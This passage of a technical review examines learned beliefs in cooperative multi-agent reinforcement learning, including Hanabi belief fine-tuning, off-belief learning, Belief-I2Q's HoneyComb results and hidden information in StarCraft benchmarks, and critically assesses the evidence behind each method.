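The sampled hands are reliable only while partners follow the blueprint, and players who search no longer follow it. In 2022, Sokota and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning the belief model during play so that it can adapt to the policies in use. More recent planners use other generators instead of the card-by-card model, such as Quilter and colleagues' diffusion model of unseen maps.

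### Deciding when to communicate

Agents that can send messages may use beliefs to decide when a message is worthwhile. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, modifies IC3Net, a method in which agents share their memory vectors through a gate that they learn to open and close from reward. Kaman replaces the learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent turns its memory into a distribution $b^i$ over eight categories, and agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if

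$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_{t-1}^i \,\|\, b_{t-1}^j\big) > \epsilon.$$

The main test was a hunt for stationary prey. With five agents on a 10 by 10 grid, IC3Net did slightly better than the new rule. With ten agents on a 20 by 20 grid, the results over five training runs were:

| Method | Average steps (limit 80) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 75.3 | 31% |
| divergence above 0.1 | 75.5 | 28% |
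| divergence above 0.3 | 74.2 | 35% |
| divergence above 0.5 | 73.8 | 42% |
| divergence above 1.0 | 75.6 | 35% |

The best threshold beat IC3Net, but Kaman's version of IC3Net was much weaker than the original, which reportedly needed 52.4 steps. In another task, where agents have to spread out over landmarks, the gate stayed open at every threshold, so the threshold couldn't have affected what the agents did. The average reward still ranged from −237.5 to −218.3, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs. The 12-point gain over IC3Net in this task is therefore weak evidence for the method.

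The categories are also not beliefs in the strict sense, because the agents learn them from reward alone and nothing makes them correspond to hidden states. Even if the beliefs were exact, disagreement would be an unreliable sign that a message is useful. In the earlier example of the hidden switch, the two agents' bits reveal its position only when combined. Each agent has a belief of 50–50, so the divergence is zero and the gate stays closed, although exchanging bits would reveal the position. The rule also requires agents to exchange eight numbers at every step to decide whether to share a memory of 128 numbers, because they need each other's latest distributions to calculate the divergence.

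### Agreeing on an action when beliefs differ

Agents that haven't shared all their observations may still be able to choose compatible actions. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives a method for two agents that know the models of the environment and calculate their beliefs exactly. Each agent considers everything the other might have observed and finds the best joint action for each case. It then picks the joint action that is most likely to be best, or communicates if that probability is below a threshold.

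Suppose two robots must inspect one cell of a building together and want to choose the one whose condition is more uncertain. At first, the right-hand cell has a 20 per cent chance of being on fire and the lower cell 5 per cent. Each robot then takes one private reading of the right-hand cell, using a sensor that is correct three times in four, and both sensors read "empty". Each robot now gives that cell a 7.7 per cent chance of fire, so on its own information it would inspect the right-hand cell. Given both readings, the chance would be 2.7 per cent, and the lower cell would be the better choice.

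Neither robot knows the other's reading, but each can calculate that the other read "empty" with probability 0.71. The lower cell is therefore the best choice with the same probability. If the threshold is 0.7, both robots choose the lower cell without exchanging a message.

Each robot also has to check that the other will reach the same conclusion, so it runs the other's calculation for every reading the other might have had. In this example, the other robot chooses the lower cell if its reading was "empty" and the right-hand cell otherwise, so the robots agree with probability 0.71.

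Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to find the chance that both robots choose the best action, which would give 0.51 in this example. Multiplying is correct only if the two events are independent, but both depend on the same unknown reading. Here they occur in exactly the same cases, so the correct probability is 0.71. In other cases the product could be too high. The guarantee still holds when both probabilities are 1.

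The robots can agree on the best action without having each other's information, so the method also tests whether pooling their data is expected to change the predicted reward by more than a set proportion. If it is, they communicate.

In simulations of fire detection on a 4 by 4 grid, agents that planned separately chose inconsistent actions half the time. The new method reduced this to a quarter, and its agents communicated in an eighth of the planning sessions. An earlier method that also checks for consistency had the same rates. The new method scored −7.45 when judged on all the agents' data combined, compared with −7.55 for the earlier method, −7.57 for separate planning and −7.44 for full sharing. These differences are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.4 to 0.5.

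The calculation covers every combination of observations that the two agents might not have shared, so it grows quickly with the time since they last communicated. Replacing the exact beliefs with learned ones could also break Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's assumption that agents with the same data have the same belief, because two separately trained networks can give different beliefs for the same history. An agent could then consider every observation its teammate might have made and still predict the wrong action.

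## Tests with informed, uninformed and unfamiliar teammates

A belief model learns from how a team behaves during training, but the team may later behave differently. Experiments with Belief-I2Q illustrate this problem. The method did well in three tasks but poorly in a fourth, where most agents could learn about the hidden state only by watching their teammates.

### Four tasks for Belief-I2Q

Pritz and Leung, in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, used four grid worlds in which all agents share a reward:

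- In Oracle, two agents look for the one valuable treasure among three, each in its own corner. Visiting an oracle in the fourth corner reveals the right treasure for one step. Everything else is visible. An episode lasts up to 40 steps.
- In Gathering, agents collect equally valuable treasures. Each agent sees only a small area around itself, and all of them receive the combined view. Anything outside that view is hidden, even if an agent saw it earlier. The limit is 100 steps.
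- In Escape Room, agents collect keys and then unlock an exit. The keys and the exit are in random places. Areas that the agents have explored stay visible, so only unexplored areas are hidden. The limit is again 100 steps.
- In HoneyComb, ten agents start in the centre of a hexagonal field with a reward in each of its six corners. Two of the rewards are larger, but only two agents know which. Agents that reach the same corner earn a multiplicative bonus. All agents see one another's positions, and they have 25 steps. Boos and colleagues designed the original task to study groups of people.

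The comparison methods were two recurrent learners. One was I2Q with a memory network that reads each agent's history. The other was hysteretic Q-learning, which subtracts the old estimate of an action's value from the new one to get $\psi$. It then adds $\alpha\psi$ to the old estimate if $\psi$ is positive and $\beta\psi$ otherwise, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. Worse-than-expected results therefore change the estimate less, which is sensible when a teammate's exploration may have caused them.

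Belief-I2Q had better final results than both in Oracle, Gathering and Escape Room. It also learned faster in Oracle and Escape Room but more slowly in Gathering. Pritz and Leung suggest that the belief in Gathering, which covers every part of the map outside the agents' view, is harder for the policy to use at first. All three methods did poorly in HoneyComb.

The paper presents these results as learning curves from three training runs per method, without a table of final scores. Each curve shows the best settings found in a search, and Belief-I2Q had extra settings to search, such as the size of its latent variable.

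Belief-I2Q's pre-training also used labels for the true state, which the recurrent methods never received. Its lead could therefore come from the labels, from having an explicit belief, or from both. Training the recurrent networks to predict the same labels would help separate these explanations.

Pritz and Leung argue that Belief-I2Q does well when the history makes the hidden state reasonably predictable. Oracle fits this explanation, because one visit reveals the hidden state. Gathering partly fits, because a treasure that has gone out of view is probably still there unless an agent took it. Escape Room fits less obviously. If the exit is equally likely to be in any of 50 unexplored squares, the exact belief gives each a 2 per cent chance, and the latest observation already shows which squares those are. The belief can't have shown the agents where the exit was, though it may have helped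 by giving the policy a convenient summary.

### Beliefs before and after the oracle

The plots for Oracle described earlier average one agent's beliefs over 100 episodes. Before the visit, the belief is wide and lies near the midpoint of the treasures. One step after the visit, the beliefs form three distinct groups that match the true locations.

The spread is an average over individual beliefs, so it doesn't come from combining confident beliefs that disagreed. However, the agent may have been able to read the location from its latest observation, so a plot from ten steps later would test memory better. Pritz and Leung acknowledge that the other agent may also have reached a treasure already and ruled it out.

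They show no such plots for HoneyComb, where they would be most useful.

### Why HoneyComb failed

Pritz and Leung blame the random play used in pre-training, in which the informed agents' movements contained no information about the rewards. The model therefore could not learn to infer the rewards from those movements, and it stayed fixed when the agents began to learn.

Suppose every pair of corners is equally likely to have the larger rewards. There are 15 pairs, and each corner has probability $\frac13$ of being one of the better two. If everyone moves at random, these probabilities remain the exact belief for an uninformed agent throughout the episode, so a model that outputs them has no estimation error.

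Suppose the informed agents learn to pick one of the better corners at random and walk there together. An uninformed agent that knows which teammates are informed sees them approach corner 1. Only five of the 15 pairs include that corner, so the probability that it is one of the better corners rises to 1, and the probability for each other corner falls to $\frac15$. The old model still assigns equal probability to all 15 pairs, so its estimation error is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. As with agents A and B, the exact belief has changed because a teammate's policy has changed. The state was unpredictable in the training data but could become predictable under better policies.

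This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, for two reasons. First, the recurrent methods learned from current play instead of a fixed set of random episodes, and they failed too. Second, Belief-I2Q's policy also receives the latest observation, which includes everyone's position. All agents start in the centre, so a teammate's position already shows which way it has gone. An uninformed agent that can recognise the informed ones could learn to follow them without any belief about the rewards.

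Alternatively, the informed agents may never lead. Suppose an ordinary corner pays 1 per agent and a better one pays 2, and the bonus multiplies each agent's payment by the number of agents there. If all ten meet at an ordinary corner, the team earns 100. If one informed agent goes to a better corner instead, the team earns only $81 + 2 = 83$. The team would earn 200 if everyone followed, but until the others learn to follow, each informed agent does better by staying with them. Its movements then reveal nothing, and a belief model trained on current play would also stay at $\frac13$.

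A third possibility is that ten separate learners would struggle to meet at one good corner even if they all knew where the larger rewards were. Three experiments could separate these explanations:

| Change to the experiment | If the outdated belief is the obstacle | If nobody leads | If agents can't gather even when informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrain the belief model on current play | improves | stays poor | stays poor |
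| make the informed agents walk to a better corner, but keep the old belief model | stays poor | improves | stays poor |
| show every agent the true state | improves | improves | stays poor |

Several obstacles could be present at once, so combining the changes would also help. Researchers could measure the belief directly by training a new model on the current team's histories and true states. If the new model predicts the better corners well and the old one doesn't, the old model is outdated. If no new model does better than $\frac13$ for each corner, the uncertainty may be irreducible for that team.

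More training runs would also help. If a method learned to lead and follow in one run out of five, this behaviour would be absent from all three runs of a three-run test about half the time.

### Unfamiliar histories and changed meanings

A change in behaviour can make a belief model less accurate in two ways. In covariate shift, the agent meets histories that were rare or absent in training, but the exact belief for each history stays the same. In concept shift, the exact belief for a given history changes. Both probably occur in HoneyComb. An agent that moves at random for 25 steps typically ends only four or five cells from where it started, so an agent that heads straight for a corner produces unfamiliar histories. Its movements may also now carry information about the hidden state, which would cause concept shift.

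In *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of such changes in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own hands. Players try to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. A perfect score is 25.

They first trained a belief model on games between fixed policies that scored about 24. During the test, some players searched for better moves instead of following those policies. The loss is in nats per hidden card, averaged over 300 games:

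| Players that search | Belief from the rules alone | Trained belief model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| one | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| all | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The rows use different information, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. There is covariate shift when one player searches, and concept shift as well when all players do. Fine-tuning helps most when all players search, but it helps even when nothing has changed, apparently because a network of limited size can't be equally accurate for every history.

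Belief fine-tuning updates the network at every turn. It samples possible states from the current belief, simulates one step with the policies the players are actually using, and trains the network on the simulated states and observations. Sokota and colleagues used 10,000 training steps per decision. Because the samples come from the previous belief, errors in that belief can carry over.

The more accurate beliefs also led to better play when both partners searched:

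| Version of Hanabi | No search | Search with trained belief | Search with fine-tuned belief | Search with exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, 8 hints | 24.23 | 24.35 | 24.58 | 24.62 |
| 5 cards, 2 hints | 22.99 | 23.35 | 23.69 | 23.76 |
| 7 cards, 4 hints | 23.67 | 23.71 | 24.18 | too expensive to calculate |

In the first two versions, the fine-tuned belief achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement from the exact belief, while the original model achieved 31 and 47 per cent. With the original model, search also greatly overestimated how much its new policy would improve on the old one. Search picks the plan that looks best under the belief, so it tends to favour plans that look good because of the belief's errors.

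Fine-tuning needs a simulator and the teammates' current policies. Belief-I2Q's agents have neither after pre-training, so they couldn't use fine-tuning to correct their beliefs in HoneyComb.

### Teammates that are still learning

*Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that all teammates follow the same policy and that a fixed function can stand in for each agent's belief. Such assumptions are hard to defend in decentralised training, because every agent's policy keeps changing and no agent has access to the others' policies.

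*Dynamic Belief for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning* (Zhai, Peng and colleagues, 2023) instead trains each agent to predict what its visible teammates will do next. The learned belief is therefore about teammates' policies, not the hidden state. Agents get the correct answers by watching their teammates, so training needs no privileged state information.

To keep up with changing policies, each agent searches its 800 most recent steps for the 5 per cent whose observations best match the present one. From its teammates' actions at those steps, it forms a distribution over a vector that summarises their behaviour. The agent uses a sample from this distribution to help predict their next actions and as an input to its own policy.

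On five maps of the original StarCraft benchmark, the method won 100 per cent of its battles on three, 96.9 per cent on one and 48.4 per cent on the hardest. MAPPO, whose agents trained with shared information, won 88.3 per cent on the hardest map and had the same win rates as the method on the other four. The method learned much better policies than three methods whose agents trained separately without learned beliefs about the hidden state.

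A test in Traffic Junction, where cars have to cross without colliding, compared parts of the method:

| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| no belief | 73.44% |
| belief that assumes fixed teammates | 71.87% |
| with a distribution over teammates' behaviour | 75.00% |
| with the distribution and recent histories | 85.94% |

All four figures are multiples of $\frac1{64}$. If the test had 64 episodes, the first three methods differed by only one or two collisions, and only the complete method was clearly better than the others. On one StarCraft map, however, using a belief that assumed fixed teammates was clearly worse than using no belief.

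Zhai and colleagues also tracked how much weight the policy gave the belief. The weight fell at the start of training, when teammates acted almost at random, and rose once their behaviour became predictable. Belief-I2Q's pre-training stops before that point. In HoneyComb, such a belief could help an agent predict where an informed teammate will go, which may be enough to follow that teammate. But it would be of little use if the informed agents never led.

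### Beliefs that ignore conventions

Partners that have never met pose a harder problem, because they may use different conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a belief model trained on random play. If a random partner hints that a card is green, the card is green, but the choice of hint implies nothing else. The belief therefore contains only the literal information in the observations and doesn't depend on a convention that a stranger might not share.

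Off-belief learning then trains a policy to do as well as possible, assuming that the random policy chose all past actions and the new policy will choose all future ones. The second assumption matters because a random partner would waste any information it received. In games where players take turns, this procedure provably has a unique solution for a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, so separate training runs should arrive at compatible policies.

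In a small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also opt out for 0.5 points. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Agents that train together use the light as a code, but half of the training runs use the opposite code to the other half. When agents from different runs meet, they score 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. With off-belief learning, Alice gives up the 5 points to show Bob the pet, and every pairing scores 5.

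The method can be repeated. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if they came from level 1, and so on. In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues compared the levels with SAD, an ordinary method in which agents train together, and Other-Play, which stops agents from building codes on arbitrary labels such as the names of colours. Clone Bot imitates human players, and Colour Bot and Rank Bot prefer hints about colours and numbers respectively:

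| Method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With Colour Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 7.29 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
| level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

Other-Play's score with Rank Bot is a special case, because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent. The SAD agents also used a different network design. Higher-level off-belief agents generally did better, but the score with Rank Bot fell after level 2. Interpreting a partner's actions more helps only if those actions mean what the agent thinks they mean.

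The literal belief at level 1 is much like the one that Belief-I2Q learned in HoneyComb. The later levels suggest alternating between training the policy and retraining the belief as a remedy, but this might not be enough. A level 1 informed agent would expect its teammates to infer nothing from its movements. With the payoffs in the earlier example, it would stay with the group, so level 2 would have nothing to learn from it.

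Imitations of human players are also only a substitute for real partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers stronger imitations, trained on more than 100,000 human games and then improved with reinforcement learning. It also openly releases 3,079 human games, which researchers could use to train and test beliefs about human partners.

### When random play is poor training data

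Even a belief meant to contain only literal information can fail when the model learns it from random games. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem at level 1 of off-belief learning. The random policy scores almost nothing, while the policy that uses the belief scores about 20, so the latter's games are longer and reach situations that were rare in the model's training data. The target is still the belief about a random partner, so this is covariate shift without concept shift.

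They used a version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, which makes random games even shorter. They counted how often the model could produce a hand consistent with the known facts. A hand that contradicts them has probability zero under the exact belief, so a model that produces one has an estimation error. The count is therefore a useful test even when nobody has calculated the exact belief.

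When impossible hands were not filtered out, the model produced a valid hand at only about 83 per cent of steps with ordinary training, compared with more than 99.5 per cent with the new method, off-team belief learning. Agents trained with the ordinary model scored 16.71 when paired with agents from other training runs, and those trained with the new one scored 21.15. When the program could reject impossible hands and draw again, the scores were much closer, at 20.17 with ordinary training and 21.05 with off-team belief learning.

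Off-team belief learning takes half of its histories from games played by the better policy. For each history, it samples a possible hand from the current belief, simulates the next move as if the random policy had made it, and trains the model on the result. The model therefore trains on realistic situations but still learns what a random partner's actions would imply.

Cui's experiment is strong evidence that random play can be poor training data for a belief model. It supports part of Pritz and Leung's explanation. The remedy wouldn't be enough for HoneyComb, though, because an uninformed agent with a perfect belief about randomly moving teammates would still give each corner a probability of $\frac13$.

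### Learning from many partners

Instead of ignoring conventions, a model can try to work out which one its partner is using. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, trained belief models on Hanabi games by one, six or twelve policies, then tested them on games by policies that the models had never seen. The policies came from 13 SAD training runs and 12 Other-Play runs. The SAD policies averaged 23.97 with themselves but only 6.26 with one another. (Hu and colleagues' figure of 2.52 was for 12 SAD policies from the same collection.)

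Models trained on several policies predicted an unseen policy's hidden cards almost as well as a model trained on that policy. They can do this because the history includes earlier hints and what followed them, which a model trained on several conventions can use to find one that fits. The paper calls what these models learn a generalised belief.

Muglich and colleagues then trained a policy to cooperate with six partners and tested it with the rest. Adding the belief model's memory to the policy's input raised the average score with unseen SAD partners from 10.29 to 12.36. The score with unseen Other-Play partners rose from 17.49 to 18.30, but the evidence for that gain is weak (p ≈ 0.06). A belief model trained only on SAD policies raised the score with Other-Play partners to 18.11.

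A good belief isn't enough for an agent to work well with an unfamiliar partner. The best score with unseen SAD partners, after adding search, was 12.47, about half of what those partners score with themselves. A belief can help an agent understand its partner's hints, but it doesn't help the partner understand the agent's hints.

Other methods use a more limited belief about which known partner an agent has met. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, place an agent in an existing team and train a recurrent network to output probabilities $p_k$ for $K$ known combinations of team and task. The agent has a separate policy $\pi^k$ for each, and acts on their mixture:

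$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(h)\, \pi^k(a \mid h).$$

The network learns only from the agent's own actions and observations and a label for the team and task in each episode. It never needs the environment's true state or the teammates' actions. In the reported tests, it could identify known teams and help them in grid worlds with up to 970,200 states.

The probabilities always add up to 1 over the known combinations, so the network's output can't show that a team is new. Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly leave out that case. Their printed loss is also wrong for training such a network, because it is the entropy of the network's own output, which is lowest when all the probability is on one team, even the wrong one. The text describes the loss as cross-entropy, which would penalise a low probability for the correct label.

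*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) predicts what an unfamiliar partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion in Overcooked. Its network outputs a separate probability for each intention, so several can be high or all can be low. The training labels are a form of privileged information because they come from the environment.

### Comparing a literal belief with real play

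Hanabi also allows a direct test of whether partners' choices convey more than literal information. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates an exact belief from the hints' literal content and the visible cards, then uses it to find the probability that each card a player plays will fail. For example, if a card has eight equally likely identities and three would fit, the probability of failure is $\frac58$. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

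Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what it has seen, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results. The literal belief is then calibrated for the cards that players choose. If the first two conditions hold but the gap persists, the partner's choices contained additional information.

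In 425 games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal belief predicted. Players chose cards that failed 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent if they had always chosen the card that looked safest under the literal belief. That belief was correct about everything it took into account, but it did not include why partners chose their hints. The games came from an online community with published conventions, and casual players might rely less on such conventions.

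Under the literal belief, the plays people made with three older AI partners had similar average risks of failure, from 38 to 41 per cent depending on the partner. The actual failure rates ranged from 14.4 to 34.4 per cent. The gap between estimated and actual failure was largest with an AI that reasoned about intentions and smallest with one that didn't. Two people made more than half of these plays, but the contrast with the weakest partner also held within individual players.

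The test also supports the interpretation of the off-belief agents. From level 1 to level 5, the average literal risk of the cards they played rose from 7.8 to 24.1 per cent, but the gap grew from 1.6 to 21.7 points, so their actual failure rate fell from 6.2 to 2.4 per cent. A zero gap is harder to interpret, because an agent that plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero however informative its partner is.

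The extra information can mislead a player whose partner doesn't share the same convention. In an example from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two language models played a small version of Hanabi with one life. GPT 5.2 held two 1s. An earlier hint had already identified one of them, a yellow 1 that was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to identify the other, a playable red 1. GPT 5.2 inferred that both cards were playable and chose the older one. The hint didn't reveal either card's colour, but GPT 5.2 interpreted it using a convention that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't following.

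## How much hidden state the standard tests contain

A learned belief can improve a team's play only if the environment hides something important and the agents' histories help predict it. Much of the evidence on teams comes from battles in StarCraft II, and the original battles hid very little that mattered.

### What the StarCraft battles hide

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced 14 of these battles under the name SMAC. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. Within a sight range of 9, an agent observes every living unit's position, type, health and shields, along with its teammates' last actions. It cannot distinguish a teammate outside this range from a dead one. The true state covers the whole map and is available only during training.

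Most of what an agent needs is in view, because it can shoot only at enemies within a range of 6 and the armies start close together. They also start in the same places every time, so a team might win by memorising a sequence of moves. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested this with policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. With MAPPO, these policies did as well as ordinary ones on several maps, including 3s5z, where three Stalkers and five Zealots fight an identical army. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX, another standard team method, learned a good policy this way on all but four maps.

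SMACv2 randomises the unit types and starting positions and gives each type its true sight and attack ranges. With these changes, a policy that sees only the time step fails on every map. This shows that agents must now use their observations, but not that the observations leave out anything important, because randomisation creates no hidden state if the agents can see the result.

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that another needs and cannot infer from its own observation. They built a harder version of SMACv2 to create this condition. In this version, the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, but its teammates may never see it, even at close range. Agents normally receive a list of permitted actions, including which enemies they can attack. Hiding enemies made little difference when agents had this list,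 so the researchers removed it.

In battles of six agents against five enemies, MAPPO and QMIX came close to winning consistently on some maps when each agent could see every enemy in its range. When only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it, they struggled to reach even modest win rates. The rest of the task was the same, so the hidden information explains the difference.

### Cutting the sight range

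Before testing GlobeDiff, Yang and colleagues cut the agents' sight range in SMAC-v2 from 9 to 3, and MAPPO's win rate fell by only about 0.03. They concluded that the agents' observations still contained enough information, so they hid enemies' types and hit points in their main tests.

Their conclusion is plausible, but a small drop could have other causes. If the agents still received the list of permitted actions, it could have revealed enemies beyond their sight range. A wider view can also make learning harder. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained QMIX on the SMAC map MMM2 with sight ranges of 9, 15 and 21, and the win rates were 69, 57 and 19 per cent respectively. The wider views included everything in the narrower ones, so the agents can't have lost information. In a food-gathering game, agents that could see the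 whole map scored 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.80 when an algorithm chose the sight range during training.

Cutting the range from 9 to 3 may therefore have both removed useful information and made learning easier. If the two effects nearly cancelled, the win rate would hardly change even though the hidden information mattered.

The effect of removing enemy features also depends on the map. On 6h vs 8z, where GlobeDiff made its largest gain, all eight enemies are Zealots, so hiding their types removed no information and only the missing hit points could matter. They probably did, since Ellis and colleagues found that enemy health was the most important single feature for predicting QMIX's value estimates in SMACv2. But an agent can't count hits by teammates it doesn't see, and a win rate doesn't show how well the agent's history predicts the enemy's remaining health.

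### MessySMAC and AERIAL

In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under State Uncertainty*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues criticise SMAC because its observations contain no noise and its starting states hardly vary. Their variant, MessySMAC, adds both kinds of randomness. In the main experiments, the units take ten random steps before each battle begins, and the measured values in an observation change sign with a probability of 15 per cent.

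Noise that flips the signs of observed values may hide less than it seems to. Distance and health are never negative, so a minus sign on either shows that the sign has been flipped. If all the values flip together, a network can learn to undo the change from that one observation. If they flip independently, the network can still recover the distance to an enemy but may not be able to recover its direction.

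The same researchers' method, AERIAL, changes how agents train. QMIX uses a central network that receives the true state and combines the agents' action values into one value for the team. AERIAL gives this network the agents' memory vectors instead, and an attention layer relates them to one another. It does this because the true state doesn't show what the agents know, which is much the same objection that Baisero and Amato make to critics that see only the state.

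Phan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-agent tiger game. Each agent can listen, at a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The agents lose 50 if both open the tiger's door and gain 20 if both open the other door. Suppose the tiger is on the right, but one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. A value function that is given the true state assigns a value of 20 to opening the left door. Based on what the agents have heard, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening either one together has an expected value of −15, and listening again is better.

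*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), a later version of the paper, reports that AERIAL averaged about 0 in a four-step game where the best possible average is 4.8. Methods that trained on true states averaged about −15, which is what a team gets by opening a door without listening. AERIAL without its attention layer averaged about −8, usually because both agents listened four times and never opened a door.

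In the original SMAC, AERIAL and QMIX both won 95 per cent of battles on 3s5z. AERIAL led by 77 to 67 per cent on 5m vs 6m, while QMIX led by 59 to 52 per cent on 2c vs 64zg. In MessySMAC, AERIAL did best on all six maps, so the noisier test separated the methods more clearly. A version of AERIAL whose central network received the raw joint history and the true state did worst on all six maps, even though it had more information.

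AERIAL's agents receive the same observations as QMIX's when they act, and neither method outputs a belief. The results are therefore evidence about how to train agents under uncertainty. They don't show how much the agents infer about the hidden state.

### Conventions in place of inference

A team can also succeed without inferring anything. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

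| Network and input | Score with the original team | Score with two unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| recurrent, with observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| memoryless, with observations | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| recurrent, no observations | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| memoryless, no observations | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents that observed nothing did almost as well as the others because the team had settled on fixed patterns of action. Such a convention lets an agent predict a teammate's next action before observing anything. It can be the best policy, as it was for the two rescuers when the penalty for splitting up was high. But a team that succeeds by following a convention has not shown that its agents can infer hidden information.

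The researchers then trained two agents from scratch with two fixed partners, each of which repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. The partners didn't learn, so the agents couldn't agree on a convention with them and had to work out where each partner was in its cycle. Recurrent networks learned to do this, memoryless networks did worse, and agents without observations failed. So the recurrent networks in the first experiment were capable of inference, but the game didn't require it.

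### Measuring the value of memory

In a larger study, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared recurrent networks with networks that see only the current observation. They used ten training runs per method in 37 scenarios, and memory gave a statistically significant advantage in 16:

| Benchmark | Scenarios in which memory helped |
|---|---|
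| MPE, simple tasks with moving particles | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC: original maps | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX: maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax, robots with several controllers | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original version | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 |

The result for the original StarCraft maps is surprising, since Ellis and colleagues found that agents could win many of them while observing only the time step. One possible explanation is that a recurrent network can count time steps, while a network that receives only the current observation cannot. The median gains from memory were largest on 2s3z and 3s5z, two of the maps where policies that observed only the time step had matched ordinary ones. SMAX differs from SMAC, so the comparison is loose, but a gain from memory doesn't have to come from inferring hidden state.

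The result for Hanabi is misleading in the opposite direction. Sokota and colleagues' belief model used the history to predict hidden cards much better than the rules alone allow, so the history does contain useful information. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms they tested did not use memory well in this game.

They also try to measure whether one agent's private information matters to another. Their measure is the conditional mutual information

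$$I(h_i; a_j \mid h_j),$$

which is how much agent $i$'s history helps predict agent $j$'s action once $j$'s own history is known. Under decentralised execution, the exact value is always zero. Agent $j$ chooses from $h_j$ alone, so nothing that $i$ knows can improve the prediction.

The positive estimates in 26 of the 37 scenarios must therefore be artefacts of the approximations. The researchers compare each estimate with one from shuffled actions, but shuffling also breaks the link between $j$'s actions and its own history, so it doesn't correct the problem. Positive estimates were much more common in Overcooked V2, which hides more from each player, so the estimates may be related to private information in some other way.

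A better measure would be $I(h_i; s \mid h_j)$, the information that $i$'s history adds to $j$'s about the hidden state. It is one bit for the hidden switch, whose position the agents can find only by combining their two bits.

In some recent benchmarks, agents start without a specific piece of information. In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026), two agents must move objects without knowing which categories need both of them. They can't learn this through ordinary observation, but the requirement is the same for every relevant object in a category throughout an episode, so they need to confirm it only once. In one task in *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language models, each of two agents receives a different part of the information needed to answer a question. In such tasks, researchers can determine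 exactly when an agent's history contains the missing fact.

### Five policies to compare

A sound test would compare policies that receive different inputs: the true state, the exact belief, a learned belief, the raw history, or only the current observation. Suppose an agent hears three answers from the unreliable adviser, one at a time and without penalty, and then opens a box. An agent that knows the true state always wins. The best policy wins 78 per cent of the time with the exact belief, and 67 per cent with only the latest answer. Suppose a policy with a learned belief wins 75 per cent of the time, and a recurrent network trained on reward alone wins 71 per cent.

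| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| true state and exact belief | 22 | the loss from irreducible uncertainty |
| exact belief and learned belief | 3 | the loss from estimation error |
| learned belief and raw history | 4 | the advantage of a separate belief over a memory trained on reward |
| raw history and current observation | 4 | what the recurrent network gained from memory |
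| exact belief and current observation | 11 | the most that memory could add |

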